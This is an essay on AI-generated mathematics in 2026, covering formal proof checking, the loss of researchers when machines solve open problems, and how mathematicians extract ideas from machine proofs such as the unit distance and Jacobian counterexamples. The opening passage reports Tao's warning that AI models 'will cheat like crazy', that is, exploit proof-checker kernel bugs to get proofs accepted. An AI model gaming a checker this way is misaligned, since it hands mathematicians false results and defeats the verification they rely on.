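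AI makes this worse in one respect. A human author is unlikely to stumble on a kernel bug, since exploiting one usually takes very odd code. But rewarding an AI system for every accepted proof also rewards it for finding such code, and Tao warns that AI models "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal".

The comparison with a house of cards no longer holds once somebody finds the bug, because developers can fix the kernel and recheck every file in the library. Any proof that exploited the bug then fails, and the software can list everything that depended on it. Nobody could do this for the Italian school, whose successors had to check the literature by hand. An undiscovered flaw in Lean is still a serious risk, but errors in a prose literature can remain there long after some people know about them.

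The evidence from formalising older mathematics also favours machine checking. DeMillo and Lipton predicted that the process would never succeed in verifying truly interesting theorems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 11 November that the startup Axiom Math had formalised the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor, and could correct them. It has also formalised the Stacks Project, a textbook of modern algebraic geometry, so a computer can now check many of the foundations that the field once rebuilt by hand. Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, which he announced in 2013 and which grew to more than 500 pages, has also been formally verified. Its status had been unsettled for 13 years, though less seriously than that of the claimed proof of abc.

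But machine checking helps only if people do it well. In May 2026 Meta claimed in a paper to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, and the code contained many errors. A reader who saw only the word "formalised" would have grouped the paper with Axiom's work.

### Containing the damage

Most of the harm comes from readers not knowing what supports a result, and labels are the easiest remedy. The *OpenAI Math Collection* puts a Lean badge on each family of results that has a formalisation. The badge is useful, but the collection's 103 families contain 188 papers, so readers can't tell from the badge alone which papers Lean has checked. A better label would give the exact theorem, its formal statement and the name of the person who compared that statement with the original problem.

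Authors can also cite an unverified theorem conditionally, as number theorists did with the Riemann hypothesis for a century. This practice is the main reason the abc dispute has not spread further. It fails when authors leave out a dependency, and Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) note in *oai-math-revised* that OpenAI's manuscripts can have incomplete citations. They have set up a public repository where mathematicians can revise the manuscripts.

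Separate archives keep unverified work from blending into the literature. OpenAI put its manuscripts in its own repository, with rules for revising and citing them, and promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them. DeMillo and Lipton dislike this arrangement because a company that posts files to its own site avoids the scrutiny that other authors face. They propose that a company pick one result, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send somebody who can defend it, at some risk to the company's reputation. An archive can also accept only work that has passed a check. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, reports that Kim Morrison has launched Palomar, a registry of Lean-verified mathematics.

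Someone still has to check the statements, and software can now do part of that work. A tool called Comparator takes a short file containing the statement of interest and checks that a long proof file proves exactly that statement, using only the permitted axioms. A specialist then has to read only the short file and the definitions it uses, which for the zeta function theorem means nine lines and a definition that number theorists already trust. Comparator could not be used on the 216 or so problems that came without a complete Lean proof. Until somebody formalises or referees those papers, the safest way to use their results is as explicit assumptions.

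## How solved problems can lose their researchers and students

Proof checkers and careful labels can keep false results out of a field, but people sometimes abandon a field whose results are all correct. This happened in the 1970s to a branch of geometry in which William Thurston, working without a computer, was proving theorems faster than most people could learn them.

### Thurston and foliations

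A foliation fills a space with thin layers that fit together smoothly, like the pages of a closed book. Parallel circles form a foliation of a doughnut's surface. The surface of a ball has no foliation. Lines of latitude on a globe, for example, shrink to a point at each pole. When Thurston took up the subject as a graduate student, it was attracting people from several branches of mathematics.

According to *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020), Thurston's first paper on foliations appeared in 1972, and two years later he published three more containing a series of breakthroughs. In 1976 he finished showing that a closed space (one of finite size with no edge) has a foliation with layers one dimension smaller than the space itself exactly when its Euler characteristic is zero. For a surface, the Euler characteristic is the number V − E + F from Euler's formula, which is 2 for a ball and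 0 for a doughnut.

Within a couple of years, Thurston recalled, "a dramatic evacuation of the field" began. Mathematicians told him they were giving or receiving advice to stay out of foliations because he was cleaning the subject out. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and he soon turned to other things too.

Thurston did not think people left because the questions had run out. Many interesting ones remained, and he thought most were probably within reach. According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, he had called for more work in the introduction to his 1976 paper. He wanted people to return to his predecessors' geometric methods because his own method produced foliations that were hard to picture. Some four decades later, Gaël Meigniez went back to Thurston's ideas and found that in four or more dimensions, every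 connected closed space with Euler characteristic zero has a foliation in which each layer passes arbitrarily close to every point. No such foliation exists on the three-dimensional sphere.

By 1993, Thurston thought few mathematicians understood the theory even as it had stood in the 1970s. This is close to what the medallists fear, because people understood the subject less well some years after a burst of correct theorems than they had at the time.

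Thurston blamed himself for part of it. His papers assumed background that nobody had written down, and they included remarks such as "the Godbillon-Vey invariant measures the helical wobble of a foliation", which mystified most readers. Many students found the key proofs too hard to learn. He had also thought his colleagues wanted only answers they could apply to further questions, when they also wanted to understand things for themselves and needed theorems of their own for their careers.

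He behaved differently when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that every such space breaks into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries, and proved it for a large class of spaces called Haken manifolds. He explained his ways of thinking in course notes and mailed them to about 1,200 people. He also talked experts through the details, and he was slow to publish theorems he could already prove, which left other people room to earn credit. Some of them published different proofs of his theorem, and the concepts they developed led to further mathematics. The subject was thriving when he wrote. Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture about ten years later by a quite different method, much as Thurston had expected.

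Most of the evidence for this comparison is Thurston's memory of two fields, and three-dimensional geometry may have been the richer subject. *As Thurston Says*, a critique of how writers on education use this essay, warns that mathematicians' opinions about their subject vary widely and change over time, so a quotation from a famous one settles little. But Thurston was describing his own mistake, and colleagues told him at the time that they were steering students away.

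An AI company would find it hard to copy Thurston's second approach, which took years of teaching and a willingness to hold proofs back. AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, instead wants companies to publish quickly, which at least keeps people from spending years on a problem that a machine has secretly solved. Thurston thought the two worst things he could have done were to keep his discoveries to himself and to present "an unassailable and hard-to-learn theory with no practitioners". A company that immediately publishes an opaque proof avoids secrecy but may well end up with such a theory.

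### Why a second proof earns so little

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes how he spoiled what he considers his best theorem. He saw the proof one morning while preparing his last invited conference talk, and had time only to add the result as an informal remark at the bottom of the final slide. He had already left academia to found a machine-learning company, so he hoped that some young mathematician would work it out properly. He now calls this stupid, because he thinks his announcement "killed the incentive" for others to produce a proper proof, even though nobody had seen one. It's also possible that few people read the remark.

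Bessis sums up the unwritten rules of his former profession as zero points for definitions, less than zero for exposition, and the best jobs for whoever proved the hardest theorems. These rules had some logic, because a hiring committee can't easily judge whether a new definition in a distant subfield is good, but it can see when somebody has solved a problem that experts had failed to solve for forty years. Until recently, nobody could solve such a problem without new ideas. Bessis made his name by solving a classical problem called the K(π,1) conjecture for a certain family of groups. He is prouder of two definitions. One of them was the key to that solution, and it appeared in a preprint he never submitted to a journal.

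A second proof gives the committee much weaker evidence, because its author knew from the start that the statement was true, may have borrowed from the machine's proof, and could have asked another machine for a different proof.

Suppose a first proof of the round-trip conjecture is worth 100 points to a young specialist's career, and a clearer second proof is worth 10. If she works on the conjecture for three years, she has a 20% chance of finding a proof. A safer project would give her 8 points for certain. While the conjecture is open, working on it gives her an expected 0.2 × 100 = 20 points, so she works on it. Once an AI company has published a proof, the expected value falls to 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, so she switches to the safer project.

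She may also leave before anyone has solved the conjecture. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that a machine will solve it first, the conjecture is worth 0.2 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10) = 7.4 points, and the safe project looks better. These numbers are invented, but some mathematicians now expect machines to solve problems before they do. Quanta Magazine reported that Scott Aaronson does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

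Departures can also lead to more departures. Thurston observed that most mathematicians have trouble staying excited about a subject, even when they are making progress, unless they have colleagues who share the excitement. He also noticed that a mathematician of average standing who proves an important theorem often becomes much more productive afterwards. Other people take her more seriously, she gains confidence, and she can usually apply her new way of thinking elsewhere. When a machine solves a field's main problem, no mathematician in the field gets these benefits from proving it.

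Something similar happened in early 2026 to people who write formal proofs. Members of the Lean community had spent years formalising Maryna Viazovska's work on the densest ways to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, which helped win her a Fields Medal in 2022. According to Bessis, the startup Math Inc built on their work, went silent, and then announced a complete formal proof of about 200,000 lines. The volunteers could still have turned this code into clear, reusable library material, but Bessis saw no social reward left for doing so, because Math Inc had already won the credit for being first. Patrick Massot, an expert in formalised mathematics, predicted that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose less shiny projects, much the same advice that students in the 1970s had heard about foliations.

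### People who look for another proof anyway

Some second proofs have advanced mathematicians' careers. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out among large numbers. Both used the calculus of complex numbers, and the English number theorist G. H. Hardy thought a proof without it was very unlikely. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found one in 1948. It was valuable because experts had wanted a proof of that kind and thought it might not exist. Selberg received a Fields Medal in 1950, partly for this work. The two men had competed to be first, and they fell out over who deserved the credit.

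Doubt can also be a motive, as it was for the team that replaced the first four-colour proof. Curiosity is the motive least affected when a machine finds a proof first. Dana Moshkovitz still wants a more natural proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, writes that he would be interested if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years about configuration spaces (spaces that record the possible positions of several points). But he would not consider the work done if he still didn't see why the answer was true, for instance because the proof was a huge list of cases.

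Gowers's group in Cambridge was trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights, and he says one of the main motivations for the work has disappeared. He still thinks the question of how people find proofs is interesting and worth the effort.

But Moshkovitz and Gowers have established careers, and a researcher whose contract runs out in two years may not be able to take the same attitude. Idrissi says that somebody has to connect and explain the new results, and that this takes time and recognition. In the worked example, the young specialist would stay if a clearer second proof were worth 50 points, since 0.2 × 50 = 10 is more than 8. Mathematicians decide how much a second proof counts. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, observes that they have far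 more control over hiring, publishing and training than over trillion-dollar companies, and Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for explanations.

### What Gowers learned by failing

Open problems also give people something to practise on, as Fermat's Last Theorem did for Gowers when he was a boy. He started with the case n = 3, which says that no cube is the sum of two smaller cubes, then tried the simpler problem of showing that the difference between two successive cubes is never a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time.

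He tried other powers and found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always gave a constant sequence, in which every entry is n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 6 for cubes). This got him no closer to Fermat's theorem, though it prepared him well for later lessons on difference sequences. He admits he has partly reconstructed the story from memory after half a century.

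Gowers told this story to support the medallists' point that people learn from thinking about a problem whether or not they solve it. He did not sign their declaration because it makes conceptual understanding the primary goal and problem-solving only a tool. His essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, written about 25 years ago, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and see understanding as a very important means to that, to those who mainly want to understand, and see problems as the means. He thinks the declaration could seem to imply that temperaments like his are wrong, and says that the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman, who did not sign either, has a very similar attitude. Gowers agrees that mathematics is in a crisis, and he worries about a bitter split.

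If Gowers is right that mathematicians fall on a spectrum from problem-solvers to theory-builders, machine proofs will affect them very differently. After a machine proves the round-trip conjecture, a specialist who mainly wants to understand balanced networks still has plenty to do. A colleague who wanted to prove it herself has lost her goal, and explaining the machine's proof may not be much of a substitute. Fields that attract problem-solvers may therefore lose more people than fields that attract theory-builders, although nobody has yet measured this.

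### The problems that students can solve

A doctoral student needs a problem that she can finish in a few years, so a sensible adviser chooses one with a clear approach. Bessis thinks that AI is especially good at such problems. Often the results needed for the solution are already in the literature, but nobody has combined them. He calls this stock of unmade connections the "Overhang", and thinks that most published research draws on it. A professional mathematician typically reads a few hundred of the millions of papers in a career, whereas a company can train a model on the entire literature.

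According to Bessis, ordinary research papers both add results and keep researchers in practice. When a machine produces the results, researchers don't get that practice. When Bessis wrote this in April 2026, he thought AI was still very far from systematically beating people to such results. OpenAI released its 372 results about six months later.

On 8 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof, Tao warned that people were now mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Good problems can run out even though anybody can invent as many open problems as they like, for instance by asking for a very distant digit of π. Tao compares this to a country surrounded by ocean that runs short of drinking water. Most problems have no particular connection to anything else, or are so easy or so hopeless that nobody learns from trying them.

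To choose a good problem, researchers need a sense of how hard different problems are. A question that known methods almost answer is promising, because answering it will probably require improving those methods. Tao thinks AI has made these differences in difficulty harder to see in many areas. If a model can prove a routine lemma and a forty-year-old conjecture in the same afternoon, its success doesn't show which of them lay at the edge of what people understood. It's also unclear which problems AI can solve, because the technology keeps changing and companies refused to disclose their models' failures. This makes it hard for a student to choose a problem that will still be open in four years.

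Two days later Tao put part of the blame on mathematicians. They had publicly described their aim as solving particular problems, and had played down the slow, playful exploration they did along the way. This mattered little while people were solving the problems, because they explored anyway. A machine given only the stated aim does not need to explore, so the problem gets solved without the lessons, collaborations and new questions that a human attempt would have produced.

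Unsolved problems are not about to run out. In *Math 2.0*, the slides for a talk at Caltech, Tao (2026) wrote that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive computation, and that the frontier will always keep expanding. OpenAI's model failed on roughly nine in ten of the problems it attempted. Calegari adds that the October release made hardly any progress on the main questions of the Langlands program. Even a solution to every problem in it would not have "solved number theory", he says, any more than the periodic table solved chemistry. This is more reassuring for an established number theorist than for a beginner, because the problems that defeat the best models are probably not the ones an adviser would give a second-year student.

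### Problem lists as targets

Mathematicians often share good problems by publishing lists of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI had by August 2026 had its greatest mathematical successes on questions posed by Paul Erdős, who left thousands. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field". The title presumably refers to Liu Cixin's science-fiction novel, in which civilisations hide because any that reveals itself risks destruction.

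Algebraic combinatorics connects algebra with problems of counting and arrangement. The University of Minnesota held a conference on the subject's open problems in 2022, and Sam Hopkins keeps a running list of them on a blog. Dave Anderson, who works on the subject at Ohio State University, says that such lists focus a field's attention, give graduate students and postdocs something to aim at, and have become a major part of how mathematicians reward each other. He points out that 99% of mathematicians were never going to solve a Millennium Prize problem. Most work on intermediate results like those on these lists.

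Anderson asked Claude which three problems on the combinatorics lists were most suitable for a model to attempt on its own, then set Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to work on them. He supplied no mathematics beyond the problem materials and mostly typed variations on "Keep going!" The models struggled with one problem but claimed some progress. They produced solutions to the other two in a couple of hours each. One of these two problems concerns counting matrices over finite number systems. Anderson has not checked the solutions carefully or formalised them. He says that if a journal editor had asked him in the old days whether the papers were worth refereeing, he might well have said yes.

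We can infer little about the rest of the list from two apparent solutions out of three, since a model had picked the three as the most promising. Both proofs are unverified and may be wrong, but even an unchecked proof can put a student off a thesis topic, as Bessis thinks his slide put people off. She sees that the problem may already be solved and that anybody with a subscription can produce another solution in an afternoon. If publishing a problem means losing it, the people who compile lists may start to share their best problems only with their own students and friends, leaving students elsewhere with fewer good problems to choose from.

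### Should anyone leave a problem unsolved?

Some mathematicians want to reserve certain problems for people. András Juhász argues against this in an essay published by Proofs and Prompts. He compares it to cancer researchers admitting that AI could find a cure within weeks but saying that what really matters is the understanding they gain from running the experiments. He also imagines a coachman who responds to the first cars by arguing that the real goal of travel is to enjoy the scenery. Juhász argues that if the problems matter to the public, excluding AI works against the public good, and if they don't, it is unclear why anyone should pay people to study them.

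This leaves out problems that matter to the public mainly because of what people discover while working on them, as Tao says of Navier-Stokes. Juhász would probably reply that people can study a machine's proof and generalise its techniques, but he makes that point about a readable proof that people can check, which he contrasts with a yes-or-no answer. His point is much less reassuring when the proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

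He also doubts that a field suffers when it loses its guiding problem, since most solved problems lead to deeper questions. Foliations are a partial counterexample, because people left even though good questions remained. But the story doesn't support a ban either. Thurston regretted how he had presented his theorems, and he never suggested that he should have left them unproved.

Juhász is also suspicious of the timing. He says mathematicians valued solving famous old problems above almost everything else, and began to call problems mere proxies for theory once AI overtook them at solving some. Idrissi had rejected that suspicion three weeks earlier, pointing out that Thurston made the argument in 1994, so mathematicians did not invent it to console themselves about AI. But Idrissi does not fully accept the argument, because he thinks that simply knowing a statement is true can have enormous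 value.

### Learning from a problem whose answer is known

Students have always learned most of their mathematics from problems already solved. In Gowers's story, Euler had settled the case n = 3 more than 200 years earlier. Gowers didn't know that, and it made no difference to what he learned about difference sequences. As a young man, Tao learned how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's published papers. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, reproduces a page from 1991 covered in his frustrated notes.

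An opaque proof may even do less harm to students' practice than a clear one. A student who knows only that Lean has accepted two million lines for the round-trip conjecture still has the whole problem to solve, and she knows which answer to aim for. She can't look up the key idea, because nobody has found it yet. Her difficulty is earning a doctorate, since a thesis normally has to contain something new. A new proof of a known theorem could count, but only if her examiners and future employers think it should.

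Students also have to want to do work that a machine could do for them. Ranade (2026) reports in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* that the day after the Navier-Stokes announcement, a student came to her office hours at Berkeley to talk about it and said, "I really need some therapy". Another told her they no longer felt like making any effort now that models could do everything from a prompt. Bessis quotes Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, who sees fewer students in office hours, and students who do very well on homework but far worse in exams.

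These are anecdotes, but a controlled experiment on school mathematics points the same way. In a study of nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of the students access to a chatbot while they practised. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without one. In an exam without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints and held back the answers largely avoided this harm. School exercises are very different from research, and the models were much weaker than today's, but the result suggests that easy access to answers can interfere with learning even when the problems are unchanged. Tao would likewise restrict AI quite tightly in training young mathematicians, because a student who hands in correct homework has not necessarily learned to be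 a mathematician.

It is still unclear how many people will leave mathematics or never enter it. On 2 August, the day after OpenAI released its first ten results, Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at Caltech, called language models an existential threat to the mathematical community, Coda Story reports. At Berkeley in September, Ken Ono, who had left academia for the startup Axiom Math, told about 150 students, postdocs and professors that the students might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. They were angry, according to Quanta Magazine.

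The mood had been better in July at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, where a reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future. The interviews came before the Navier-Stokes proof and the October release. Many American doctoral programmes take applications around December, so the first students to apply since then are only now making up their minds.

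## How people draw ideas out of machine proofs

A student whose problem a machine has already solved can still learn from the solution if somebody can extract its ideas. Programmers have long done similar work, because they often have to change software whose author left no explanation. Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on what it means to understand a program, compares the two tasks in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026).

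Letovsky's thesis software searched a program for patterns listed in a library and replaced each one with a call to a named subroutine. He hoped that the result would be shorter, and that a programmer who knew the library could read it in familiar terms. He suggests that a proof can become clearer in the same way. He would measure its length relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems, so that citing a known theorem adds almost nothing. An AI may also make a proof longer than necessary by repeating an argument instead of stating it once in general form. If a 1,000-line proof repeats a 30-line argument 20 times with different numbers, turning the argument into a lemma and citing it in one line each time shortens the proof to 450 lines. The lemma may also be useful elsewhere.

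Letovsky grants that there may be criteria other than size. The Riemann proof and Wolfram's axiom suggest that there are, since shortening those proofs did not by itself make them clearer. A named lemma helps people who already know it or can reuse it, and a shorter file does not guarantee that its lemmas are familiar or reusable.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He used a square grid, shrunk so that a chosen distance between grid points becomes 1. Before shrinking, a grid point has 8 neighbours at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2² and one can swap the two numbers or change their signs. It has 16 at distance √65 and 32 at distance √1,105, because 65 = 5 × 13 and 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17, and each new prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours.

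The grid has to be wide enough to contain that distance, so more neighbours require more points. With t primes of size about T, the grid needs roughly n = T^t points, and each has about 2^t = n^c neighbours, where c = log 2/log T. For primes near 100, c is about 0.15, and for primes near a million it is about 0.05. A larger grid needs more primes and therefore larger ones, so c tends to zero. Erdős conjectured that this exponent must tend to zero however the points are arranged.

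OpenAI's model avoided the need for larger primes by keeping the primes fixed and changing the number system. Grid points correspond to the numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and in this system 5 breaks into (2 + i)(2 − i). Adjoining further roots gives a system of higher degree D, in which a suitable prime breaks into D factors. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao estimates that this gives about T^(Dt/2) points with 2^(Dt/2) neighbours each. The exponent c is still log 2/log T, whatever D is, so one can make the number of points as large as one likes by raising D while keeping the same primes.

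Tao calls this estimate optimistic for two reasons. The new points form a lattice in D dimensions that is then projected onto the plane, and this lattice may be too sparse. Factorisation into primes may also stop being unique. Both problems stay manageable in certain infinite sequences of number systems, which Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to construct in the 1960s. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built such sequences in which infinitely many primes break up completely at every stage.

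The unit distances come from dividing a factor by its mirror image. For instance, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, which lies one unit from 0. In a larger system, one picks a factor from each of s mirror-image pairs and multiplies the choices together, which gives 2^s possible products. Some are "ideal" numbers that do not exist in the system, but they fall into a limited number of classes, so at least one class must contain many products. The ratios between members of that class exist in the system and yield unit distances.

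### Finding the key step and cutting the rest

OpenAI's model produced the argument in one attempt, and people then improved the wording with Codex, the company's coding agent. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version, with comments by each of the nine mathematicians involved. The shorter proof takes a few pages, and Victor Wang, one of the nine, thinks it needs only a first or second graduate course in algebraic number theory. Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to check the original, was soon convinced and spent the following weekend trying out variants.

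Readers can find the key step of a proof by removing whatever an expert could supply alone. In his comments, Gowers imagines doing this by giving an expert a series of hints. The shortest series that would let the expert rebuild the proof is a measure of how hard the proof was to find. For the unit distance problem, his first hint is to look for a counterexample, and the next is to generalise the grid. Will Sawin of Princeton suggested a further hint, to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the whole list is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 solution of a related Erdős problem would need a longer one.

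Mathematicians then simplify the proof further by removing difficulties that the theorem does not need. The model had used many primes, each once, and had to balance the number of primes against the sparseness of the lattice. After reading the proof, Sawin realised that high powers of a single prime were enough. The nine use the prime 101. The model had also built its number systems in steps of degree three, apparently because of "nuisances" with degree two mentioned in its working. Wang suggested degree two, which turned out to be simpler.

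The main idea came from the machine's proof, although most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of bounded degree and failed. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic". Sawin explains that with any one fixed number system, the best choice of primes reproduces Erdős's bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the AI's counterexample would have found one themselves in about the same time, but without the AI's proof nobody had a reason to bring them together.

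OpenAI had shown only that some c above zero works for arbitrarily large n. Others then calculated and improved it:

| Result | Value of c |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | above 0, not calculated |
| Alon and colleagues, May | about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Sawin, May | 0.014114 |
| Best known in early July | 0.03583 |
| Upper limit, known since 1984 | 1/3 |

In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) sharpened every step of the AI's argument. For example, he no longer required primes to split completely, which makes suitable number systems much easier to find. He also pointed out that a computer could search for better parameters, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (June 2026) did so. Such searches improve the constant but add little to anyone's understanding.

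A simpler construction, found with Anthropic's Mythos model, adjoins the square roots of many ordinary primes and needs less number theory. It gives a weaker result, in which c shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. Tao places this construction between the other two, because both the degree and the number of primes grow. He can imagine someone finding it first and later improving it into OpenAI's proof, which makes that proof look less like a leap.

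Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, thinks such a proof teaches something new about its subject, though only to a degree. In his view, the disproof showed that we can learn much more about arrangements of points from number theory than people had suspected, but it brought no powerful new geometric tools, as a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

### Using the idea on other problems

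A better test of whether people have extracted an idea is whether they can use it elsewhere. People first did this within eleven days of OpenAI's announcement on 20 May. Erdős conjectured that for any large set A of numbers, the number of different sums of two members, the number of different products, or both must be close to the square of the size of A. The numbers 1 to 10, for example, have only 19 different sums but 42 different products, while the powers of two from 1 to 512 have 19 products but 55 sums.

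Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) disproved the conjecture for real numbers in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, though it may still hold for whole numbers. They say that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try number systems of large degree. They build their sets by multiplying a box of integers from such a system by a collection of its units, which are integers in the system whose reciprocals are also integers in it. For example, 1 + √2 is a unit because its reciprocal is √2 − 1. The only units among the ordinary whole numbers are 1 and −1, but a system of high degree has many units of moderate size. Multiplying two units gives another unit, so many pairs of elements in the set have the same product. Because the units are moderate in size, the sums also stay within a fairly small box.

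People produced nearly all of this proof. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested one lemma, which replaced a harder theorem. Suppose that a unit u and all its counterparts under the system's symmetries have sizes between 1/φ and φ, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Then u must be 1 or −1. Otherwise, u² + 1/u² − 2 and all its counterparts would lie strictly between 0 and 1, and so would their product, which must be a whole number.

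Pohoata (2026), in *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem*, calls this idea vertical amplification, as opposed to horizontal amplification, which uses more primes. A fixed prime p can restrict a formula's values slightly. For example, x + y + (x − y)² can be rescaled so that its first part, x + y, becomes a multiple of p. The formula's values then leave the same remainders as squares when divided by p, which are only (p + 1)/2 of the p possible remainders, or three of the five when p = 5. In a number system of degree D where 5 breaks up completely, this restriction applies D times independently, so for D = 10 only (3/5)¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of the possibilities are left. Pohoata used this to refute a conjecture about how few values such formulas can take, and announced the result on 1 June.

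Models have used the idea too. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) studies how far n points, each with a line through it, can be from one another's lines. The author planned to use high-degree number systems to improve slightly on the existing bound. GPT-5.6 Pro then contributed a different choice of lattice, which the author calls the decisive new idea and which gave the best possible exponent.

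Sawin also tried to extend the method to two neighbouring problems and ran into serious obstacles. One of these problems asks how few different distances n points can determine. In the unit distance problem, each factor of a prime contributes a factor of 2, but here it contributes only slightly more than a factor of 1, and the gain is far smaller for large primes than for small ones. The number systems needed to collect enough of these gains become so sparse that the losses outweigh the gains.

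### From a formula to an explanation

Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a casual social media post, which Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes. The conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials. If such a map can be undone in the neighbourhood of every point, the conjecture says that it can be undone everywhere. Write u for 1 + xy. The counterexample sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

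u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation shows that the Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volumes, is −2 everywhere, so the map has an inverse near each point. But (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no global inverse.

Anybody can check this, but the check doesn't explain why it is true. Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a determinant of this kind could have degree 18. All 1,329 of its coefficients besides the constant one would then have to vanish. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the cancellation looks like a miracle. Others had already explained the example geometrically, and Tao rewrote their explanation with as little algebraic geometry as he could.

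The explanation replaces the calculation with a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Let L = as + bt and Q = cs² + dst + et², where s and t are variables. Their product is a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be L, so three different pairs (L, Q) give the same product.

Small changes to the cubic, however, cause no confusion. If L and Q share no root, the cubic's roots move only slightly, and one can still tell which root belongs to L. The only ambiguity left is that doubling L and halving Q gives the same product. Tao removes it by requiring the resultant, a²e − abd + cb², to equal 1. The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q share a root. One can now undo the multiplication locally but not globally, which is the property a counterexample needs.

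But the conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space, and the pairs (L, Q) with resultant 1 form a curved four-dimensional space. To remove one dimension, Tao also requires the coefficient of s²t in the product, ad + bc, to equal 1. If a is not zero, these two equations determine d and e from a, b and c. If a is zero, they become cb² = 1 and bc = 1, so b = c = 1. Polynomial formulas then identify the whole set, covering both cases, with ordinary three-dimensional space. Writing the product LQ in these coordinates gives Alpöge's formula, up to trivial changes.

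In the formula, x is the coefficient a, and the recurring expression 1 + xy is b. The three points with the same image correspond to the cubic s²t − t³/4, which factors as t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). L is t at (0, 0, −1/4), s − t/2 at (1, −3/2, 13/2), and −(s + t/2) at (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why the slice he chose is ordinary space when other slices are not. The conjecture also remains open in two dimensions. But anyone looking for more counterexamples now knows to study polynomial multiplication, a connection that is not apparent from the formula alone.

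This happened very quickly. Akhil Mathew had prompted the question, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable did work that led to the map. Alpöge announced the map on 20 July 2026. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its check in Isabelle, another proof checker, to the same day. Tao's post appeared by the next day. People worked backwards from the formula to the explanation, and a chatbot confirmed some of Tao's calculations.

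Another attempt, *Jacobian Conjecture* by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, got less far. It uses simple properties to explain which combinations of the variables appear in the formula, but leaves their coefficients as an open problem. The idea of multiplying polynomials explains both.

### What the AI tried on primitive sets

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with the primes or {6, 10, 15}. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all the members n of such a set are large, the sum of 1/(n log n) over the set is at most slightly more than 1. Jared Lichtman had proved the best previous bound, about 1.399. In the spring of 2026 an amateur, Liam Price, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which produced a proof in about 80 minutes.

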